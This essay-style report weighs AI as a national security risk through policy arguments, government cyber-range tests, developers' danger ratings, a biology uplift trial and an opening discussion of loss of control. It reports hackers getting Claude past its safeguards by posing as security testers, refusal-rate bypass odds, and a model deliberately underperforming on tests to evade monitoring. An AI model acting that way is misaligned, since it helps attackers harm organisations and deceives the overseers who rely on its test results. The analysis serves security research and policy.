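Ben Buchanan had faced the same difficulty inside the government. When he joined the Biden White House in 2021, he believed that AI would affect cyber operations and competition with China, and would keep improving as developers used more computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he recalled that he could not prove this to anyone at the time.

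By the spring of 2026 Buchanan had better evidence. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds unknown flaws in software and often combines several into one working attack. On 4 May the New York Times published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball and Buchanan, 2026), which Buchanan wrote with Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House. They opened by saying that they came from different parties and had served very different presidents, but agreed that AI posed "immediate risks to national security".

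Ball and Buchanan pointed out that AI could barely write coherent paragraphs when Biden took office and now outscored human experts in many tests. They expected it to keep improving, partly by helping researchers design its successors. Many people who fear extinction share that expectation, but Ball and Buchanan used it to argue that, unless Washington changed course, AI would overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" state that had no strong plan for protecting the country. Their remedies included tighter export controls on advanced AI chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

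The joint byline was part of the message, because critics cannot easily call a warning partisan when advisers to both Trump and Biden have signed it. The test-score evidence is less persuasive because the scores do not measure uplift.

Ball addressed that gap the same day in his newsletter post *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. He explained that previously only elite specialists could find the kinds of flaws that Mythos finds, and that AI had now automated a large and growing part of their work. Mythos made existing flaws much easier to find. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, so he now works for a company that the proposed audits would cover.

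### The America First version

Eleven days after the article appeared, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, published a fuller version of the argument, *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood told the government to reject "doomerism" but included all five of the argument's premises.

| Premise | Mahmood's version |
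|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems can uncover thousands of flaws in infrastructure that people thought secure |
| Recognised threat | Cyberattacks now; new biological weapons and faster weapons research at a date nobody can predict |
| Hostile actors obtain it | Models that anyone can download catch up with the frontier in three months on average, and no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best model |
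| Defences lag | A deadly virus designed in a laboratory will probably cost far less to make than to defend against |
| The state's job | The federal government has only a short time to prepare |

Mahmood groups the remedies into four "pillars". The government should follow what AI can do, keep America in the lead, deny advanced AI to adversaries and prepare for attacks. The second pillar includes deregulation to build AI infrastructure faster, which an accelerationist would welcome. Some of the other proposals are more aggressive than anything in Ball and Buchanan's opening. Mahmood wants the government to be able to track and "potentially disable" dangerous AI projects abroad, and wants foreign adversaries to prove, through technical checks, that they are not using AI to threaten American lives.

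The paper therefore shows that people far removed from those usually called doomers can make the argument. It also mentions, in one sentence, the growing potential for "large-scale malfunction" as AI agents take on more important work. That danger does not require a hostile actor, so the third premise does not cover it.

### Planning for the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND argue from uncertainty about what AI will do, whereas Ball and Mahmood argue from what it can already do. Chorev and Predd recall how events overturned earlier presidents' plans. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could have foreseen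 many of the underlying forces, but they mostly did not plan for the worst outcomes those forces could produce.

Since nobody can know how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want security leaders to prepare for an AI crisis whether their expectations for the technology are high or low. This argument doesn't depend on a test result. But it relies more on speculative technology than Mahmood's case does, because one of the possibilities Chorev and Predd raise is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, goes further and puts superintelligence at the centre of its security argument.

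"Assume the worst" is also a hard rule to follow, because officials can always imagine something worse and their budgets are limited. Drexel and Withers warned security professionals against fixating on worst cases at the expense of developing a useful technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, prefers to focus on the AI that exists now. The summary of his ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, calls it a strategic error to wait for a "messianic" AGI when present AI is already "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others.

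### Risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts have a standard way of comparing dangers like these, which is to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim explain it in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), produced in a joint project with the Future of Life Institute. Threat covers who might act, why and with what abilities. Vulnerability is where systems are open to failure, manipulation or misuse, and consequence is the harm that follows.

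The booklet does not give a rule for combining the three. A common method is to multiply them:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack in a given year, vulnerability is the chance that the defences fail, and consequence is the loss if they do. The result is the expected loss, or the average loss per year over a very long period.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an attempt to bring down a country's power grid, that the defences have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that a successful attack would cost $500 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $500 billion, or $1 billion a year. Now suppose that AI doubles both chances by giving more people the skill to try and helping them get past the defences. The expected loss quadruples to 0.04 × 0.20 × $500 billion, or $4 billion a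 year, although the attackers have no new kind of weapon and a successful attack does no more damage than before.

A technology that magnifies two factors at once can make an old danger much worse. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, gives a common reason for staying calm, arguing against the "hysterics" in the news because American intelligence agencies think AI simply magnifies existing threats. FAS similarly found that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. Klippenstein's point counts against talk of apocalypse but doesn't refute the security argument, since the threats AI magnifies could still become much worse.

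A government can also use the formula to estimate how much a remedy is worth. In the invented example, better defences that cut the chance of failure from 20 per cent back to 10 per cent would save $2 billion a year, even if the number of attempts stayed high. A government that spent less than that on them would save money on average.

Averages can mislead, though. At the higher figures, the chance of a successful attack is 0.8 per cent a year. Most years would cost nothing, but a successful attack would cost $500 billion, so a cautious government might pay more than the average annual loss to avoid one. The factors also affect one another, because attackers prefer weak targets and may not bother with strong ones. The real inputs are mostly guesses, and Reddie and colleagues list the shortage of evidence from real use among the main problems for policymakers.

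Even with an accurate figure, a government would not know whether the risk was acceptable. Cold War analysts helped establish how much risk society would tolerate from nuclear systems, but governments have not agreed on such a threshold for AI, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out.

Calculating risk as probability times loss works badly for extinction. Nobody can put a sensible value on the loss, and if it is large enough, even a tiny probability produces an enormous risk. The result then depends almost entirely on a p(doom) estimate that nobody can check.

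### From capability to use

A model that can hack a test network may not help an attacker in the real world. Reddie and colleagues warn that AI systems often perform less reliably in real conditions than in tests. Testers may also switch off a model's safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. Mahmood replies that anyone who steals a model can easily retrain it to remove its safeguards.

There is good evidence that hostile actors are trying to misuse AI. Besides the Iranian naval handbooks, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers Russian state spies, Chinese developers of hacking tools, weapons engineers linked to Yemen's Houthi movement and five cases involving possible work on biological weapons, according to Townhall. Google has detected attempts by people linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to use its Gemini model for hacking and espionage, according to The Conversation's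 *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

These reports support the third premise, but they do not show how much damage the users did. Anthropic said that its model had boosted the Iranian influence and surveillance operations and that the company had stopped the misuse, but it did not say how effective the operations were. A company can also monitor only its own service, so it has little way of knowing what people do with a stolen model or one downloaded from somebody else.

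Sceptics can add that most cyberattacks do not depend on rare software flaws. Attackers usually trick people, for example with a false email that asks for a password. Ball accepts this, but thinks attackers chose trickery because finding flaws was slow and expensive. If AI makes flaws cheap to find and also writes more convincing emails, defenders will have to cope with more attacks of both kinds. This forecast is reasonable, and a count of past attacks cannot refute it, because those attacks took place when flaws cost more to find.

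### From use to catastrophe

Many harmful uses of AI will fall well short of catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ordinary people suffered no known harm. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives this as one reason the public took little notice. Breakthrough Journal calls for careful scrutiny of each supposed path from misuse to disaster and finds many of them speculative.

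For cyberattacks, the usual path to catastrophe is a cascade, in which one failure sets off others in connected systems. Reddie and colleagues say that even a limited incident could spread this way and disrupt critical infrastructure. Arvind Narayanan and his co-author on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology reject the argument for existential risk, but they also take this possibility seriously. Narayanan was teaching Princeton students about it five years ago, before AI was a factor. The two complain that cyber security specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophic risks.

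They also cite Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which since 2022 has not covered severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Insurers' caution is good evidence that the loss could be huge, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. With so little modelling, any estimate of the likelihood is largely a matter of judgement.

The scale of harm from biological weapons is easier to establish, because natural pandemics provide a guide. A report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned in 2019, before Covid, that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The main uncertainty is how much AI would add to the danger, and not all specialists are concerned about it. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a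 survey of 25 experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in which 64 per cent were concerned about biological uses of AI and 41 per cent about chemical ones. With so few respondents, the survey gives only a rough idea of expert opinion.

Whether misuse becomes a catastrophe also depends on the defences, and the fourth premise, which concerns them, is strong. The same 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation for a pandemic would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Since 2009 at least eleven high-level panels have told governments how to prepare, but most of their recommendations came to nothing. Military planners may have a similar problem. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the United States designed its present defences before capable AI existed and that they cannot meet the new threats by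 themselves. Generous, Cook and Pruet work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which might gain from the work they propose for the national laboratories, but the history of pandemic planning is independent evidence that governments prepare too little.

### From catastrophe to remedy

Companies and insurers manage many risks, so a danger to the public does not automatically call for state action. But Ball argues that markets and lawsuits deal badly with very rare, very large losses. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from causing damage it could never pay for. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a later CNAS report (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), adds that AI companies lack both the security expertise and the commercial incentive to protect the national interest.

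A contributor to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University says an adversary could build its own models and train them on material that private firms do not use, such as satellite data. Company testing would miss this danger.

The principle has support in law and among professionals. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), writing for RAND, note that Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which gives the Secretary of Homeland Security duties in this field. Congress was thus willing to legislate on the possibility of extinction as well as on lesser catastrophes. In IST's survey, 93 per cent of respondents wanted mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI.

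The five premises may show that the state should act, but they do not establish which measure it should take. For that, advocates need a further premise, that a particular measure would reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Export controls on chips, for example, might slow a Chinese laboratory but would not stop a criminal who uses an American model through a stolen account.

Restricting access mostly gives defenders time, and how much that time helps depends on the threat. If freely downloadable models catch up in three months, as Mahmood says, keeping a dangerous model private gives them about three months. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that a few weeks might have been enough for software companies to find and repair their own flaws using Mythos. Vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare,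 so a government that starts on them only once a model poses a biological danger will be too late, however strictly it controls access.

Tests also need a threshold, and Ball proposes one for cyber capabilities. It would be no lower than the level of the most capable model that anyone can download, because holding back a weaker model protects nobody. Testers would examine a new model without safeguards, with the safeguards trained into it, and with the company's outside safeguards added, and then average the scores. The average could hide the danger of theft. A hypothetical model that scored 90 without safeguards, 30 with the trained safeguards and 0 with the outside ones added would average 40, but a thief could soon have a model that scored 90.

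Ball also doubts that the government should do this work alone. CAISI's budget was under $10 million, and the state has a conflict of interest. Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret, rather than letting the company fix them, so that their own spies and hackers can use them. An agency that could block releases might therefore hoard models that would make everyone's software safer. Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to check the companies' safety claims. He discloses his affiliation with Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on legislation for such bodies.

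Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. Egan and colleagues argue that safeguards take time to build and that a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. Reddie and colleagues suggest testing worst-case planning by asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether it is likely to arrive while there is still time to act.

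The scholar writing in The Conversation answers the objection that restraint would let China win by arguing that slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China. This holds only if Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances. If they do not, American restraint would leave the danger from China largely unchanged, although testing American models and protecting them from theft would still make sense.

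## What do tests of cyber and biological capabilities show?

Tests now show fairly clearly that the best AI models can carry out long cyberattacks by themselves, at least against simulated networks. The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. Nobody can safely test a whole attack, and a randomised laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. These results are relevant to the first four premises of the national security argument, which range from the models' capability to the state of the defences.

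### Attacks on weakly defended networks

UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, AISI reports.

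Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to get from an initial foothold to control of the whole system. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

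The range had no active defenders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also gave it access to the network and told it to attack. So the result supports a limited version of the capability premise, which is that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended company network once it had access. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. AISI cautioned that this failure is weak evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems around it.

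AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six could be luck, because with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that test before. AISI noted that the gain came from a new version of the same model, so a government that tests a model only once may soon be relying on an outdated result.

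### How fast the capability is growing

AISI also estimates models' "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes with a given reliability. Under AISI's test conditions, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time:

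h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the number of months the horizon takes to double. AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow 2.8-fold to about 45 minutes at the first rate, and 5.9-fold to about 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

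The exact rate is uncertain, partly because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the limits of those models' abilities. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, but allows up to 100 million on its ranges, so the time horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

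The direction of the trend is better supported. The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI performance on software tasks, gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Such rapid progress supports the premise that defences will lag, because many organisations take years to replace old systems. But AISI does not treat its curve as a forecast, and progress on self-contained tasks may not carry over to defended networks.

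### A hardened network

Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in tests AISI reported in December 2026, dealt with some weaknesses of the earlier tests. AISI spent five months building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security company. It has three separately managed sections, protected internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that automatically detects attacks on individual machines. AISI told the models to gain control of the research section and left them to work out how. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

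Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that cost, a criminal group could afford hundreds of attempts if it had a model this capable without safeguards. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which makes a true success rate below about 78 per cent unlikely, though it might not always succeed.

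In some ways the test was easier than a real attack. A faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The network had no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace defenders. AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the next version of the network.

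In other ways the test was harder than attacking a real network. Zero Energy had none of the forgotten old systems that real networks accumulate, and no employees to deceive. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it might be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It argued that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' performance. The phrase fairly describes the models' general skill, but it is less convincing about their chances against a defended company, because the router fault and the missing security team helped them.

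Haigh went further than the test results, judging it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He based this judgement on the weak security that the NCSC commonly finds. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, he wrote that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and advised them to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

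### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had already announced, on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security. This is the level above "High" in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

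Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

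Irregular, an outside company, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
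| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so Irregular did not reliably predict which challenges would be difficult for a model. The result in the last row is more important. Irregular concluded that Astra's successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets", which seems at odds with a rating that OpenAI defines by attacks on hardened systems. The two companies may use "hardened" for different levels of protection. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating. Those results fit the second condition particularly well, because the models had only a general goal and devised their own approach. The rating therefore has support from outside OpenAI, but it does not mean that Astra can break into any system.

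Astra hardly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks compared with Sol's 51. An intruder may do little harm if defenders notice it quickly, so this result suggests that the lack of a security team on AISI's range was an important omission.

### From tests to real attacks

The best-known case of an AI-run attack predates all these models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got Claude to do the work by presenting it as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation.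 The hackers broke into a few of the targets. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

The case provides more direct evidence than any test does that hostile states will use these capabilities. It doesn't show how much the AI added, because a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without it. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures labour saved, and nobody outside Anthropic could check it. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too few technical details. Anthropic also used the episode to argue that defenders need tools like Claude.

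Hostile actors who want to use a leading model have to get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring outside the model, so the true chance should be lower. But the example shows why a high refusal rate alone gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

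A second route is to wait for models that anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh used an estimate of four to six months and expected open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Mahmood gives a shorter average of three months for AI in general, but the other figures suit this argument better because they concern hacking specifically. They may not hold for the latest models. AISI warned that its comparison could not show whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

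Official records show that most damage still comes through familiar weaknesses. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts. According to the NCSC's annual report, AI is making attacks easier, faster and cheaper. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the underlying problem on years of neglect and missing basic protections.

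There are signs of a change since then. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. In December 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain had suffered more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. A sudden rise might reflect AI, better detection or a few busy criminal groups, and one month is too short to tell which. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, a forecast that can be checked by the end of 2028.

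Encryption is a clearer example of slow defences. LBC reports that the US National Security Agency warned in December that discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Anthropic, OpenAI and the internet company Cloudflare urged organisations to move faster to encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had this protection. Large organisations will take longer to upgrade their internal networks, and Horne wants them to finish by January 2031.

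### The laboratory trial

A cyber range lets a model attempt a complete attack without hurting anyone. Testers cannot let a model make and release a dangerous virus, so they test parts of the process, for example by asking the model written questions about laboratory work. Such tests can measure knowledge, but making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply directly.

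The most direct way to measure uplift is to test people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, and set them harmless tasks resembling steps in the production of a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete it.

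So few people finished that a trial of this size would probably not have detected a difference even if AI had doubled the completion rate. Hong and colleagues got more information by pooling the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

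Even a modest benefit per task could matter if it applied at every stage. Suppose a project has three stages and a novice has a 40 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. If AI raised the chance at each stage by a factor of 1.4, to 56 per cent, the chance of completing all three would rise to 17.6 per cent. The trial's participants showed no such gain, perhaps because the true benefit is smaller or because one especially difficult stage stopped most of them whatever help they had.

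The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not enable beginners to make viruses. It does not show what later models can do, because AI changed a great deal between the summer of 2025 and December 2026. It also does not show how much AI would help trained biologists, because it tested novices, most of whom lacked the manual skills that trained biologists have.

### Biological ratings and suspicious users

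The public evidence on newer models comes mainly from their developers. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for helping with known biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High, not Critical, for biological and chemical risk, according to Notebookcheck.

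The five biological cases in Anthropic's threat report of the same month support the idea that people with bad intentions may seek AI's help, but they are much weaker evidence than the espionage campaign. The hackers of 2025 got into real organisations, whereas a worrying conversation about biology doesn't show that the user had a laboratory or that the answers would have worked. Some questions that seem dangerous also have innocent explanations, since vaccine researchers need to know a lot about dangerous viruses.

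The evidence for cyber risk is stronger than the evidence for biological risk. Testers have watched models carry out complete attacks, and they can repeat an experiment a dozen times at a few hundred dollars a run. A government institute has confirmed a developer's most serious claim, and attackers have used AI against real organisations. For biology, advocates can cite a small, inconclusive trial, developers' ratings of their own models, and a few suspicious users.

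The danger could be large even if the evidence of uplift is weak. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack, so a government might reasonably spend money on vaccines and disease surveillance while it is still unsure how much AI would help an attacker. But it should be open about that uncertainty, and the public evidence does not support saying that tests have proved AI can help terrorists make a pandemic virus.

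### What a precautionary rating means

In many cases, a developer's danger rating means only that the company couldn't rule the danger out, though journalists and politicians often take it as a finding that the model is dangerous. Anthropic first introduced its stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and said it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI took similar precautions the following month, as its models approached the High level for biology.

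Astra's cyber rating shows the difference between being unable to rule out a capability and concluding that a model has it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Quoting the August statement as proof of Critical capabilities would have been wrong at the time, even though later tests confirmed them.

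Precautionary ratings make sense because missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, while unnecessary ones annoy customers and delay a product. A company might therefore reasonably apply strict protections even when it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that its model would seriously help someone make a weapon. The public can then infer from the rating that the chance isn't negligible, but not that it is high.

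Astra's High rating means only that OpenAI did not judge the model to have reached the next level, and the quality of that judgement depends on how hard the testers tried. Notebookcheck went further and took the rating to mean that the model cannot create a novel deadly virus by itself.

### How far to trust developers' own tests

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what their models can do. Alarm can help them commercially, as their critics argue, but a company that admits to dangerous capabilities may have to delay a release, pay for safeguards or restrict paying customers' access. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. These delays and limits make the Critical rating more credible than a claim with no commercial downside, though the rating may still have helped OpenAI's marketing.

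*Path to Astra* also calls the model OpenAI's "most aligned model to date". That claim helped to justify releasing the model, so it deserves closer scrutiny than the admission that the model can hack well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges limits to this evidence. Six days after the launch, the company added that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. It later corrected some health-test scores because it had misconfigured the original tests.

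Developers can also affect a result through their choice of set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models learn unfamiliar puzzle-like environments, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra. The organisation that runs the benchmark measured about 63 per cent without a new adapter (software that connects the model to the test) and 99 per cent with it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the difference to the adapter. Both scores can be accurate, but a reader who sees only the higher one can't tell how much the set-up contributed. Security tests have the same weakness, so every published score should come with details of the budget, tools and any disabled safeguards.

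Successes in these tests are generally better evidence than failures. If a model breaks into a network under properly controlled conditions, it has shown that it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools, or it may have held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when the company pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary tests, but it weakens any assurance that rests only on a low score.

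Independent testing reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Irregular worked with OpenAI and thanked the company in its report, although it also published Astra's failure on every Elite challenge. AISI has no models to sell, but it depends on developers for access before launch. So far it has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models.

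FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that government agencies build enough expertise to check claims about AI "without relying entirely on private-sector assurances". The Future of Life Institute funded the work, but the recommendation should also appeal to people who suspect AI companies of exaggerating, because a government with its own testers could expose false alarms as well as confirm real dangers. Britain has begun to do this for hacking. Doing the same for biology would need new laboratory trials with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect, including some with prior laboratory training.

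## Does losing control of AI count as a security threat?

Security officials can treat a loss of control as a threat, but it fits their usual methods less easily than misuse does. They normally ask who might attack, why and with what abilities. When an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, there may be no attacker. The security argument's third premise, that hostile actors will obtain a dangerous capability, then does not apply. Advocates must instead argue that companies or government agencies will give capable systems enough freedom to do serious harm that nobody intended.

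For years that premise rested on theory and laboratory experiments, and it was the part of the case that opponents could most easily call doomerism. Describing software as an adversary means talking about its goals, which sounds like science fiction. People who worry about AI have also accused one another of doomerism. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using a slur against people who were simply more worried than he was. Eight months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that his company's warnings had drawn accusations of "doomerism".

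Advocates have tried to get around the problem by comparing loss of control with accidents in weapons systems, untrustworthy insiders and network intrusions, all of which security officials already handle.

### An accident in a military system

Armed forces treat unreliable equipment as a security problem even when no enemy caused the failure. In 1991 a software error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and two co-authors, uses these accidents to introduce the problem of AI systems that pursue the wrong objective. Engineers can check what conventional software will do by tracing its rules, but they cannot do this with a neural network, whose behaviour emerges from up to trillions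 of numbers set during training.

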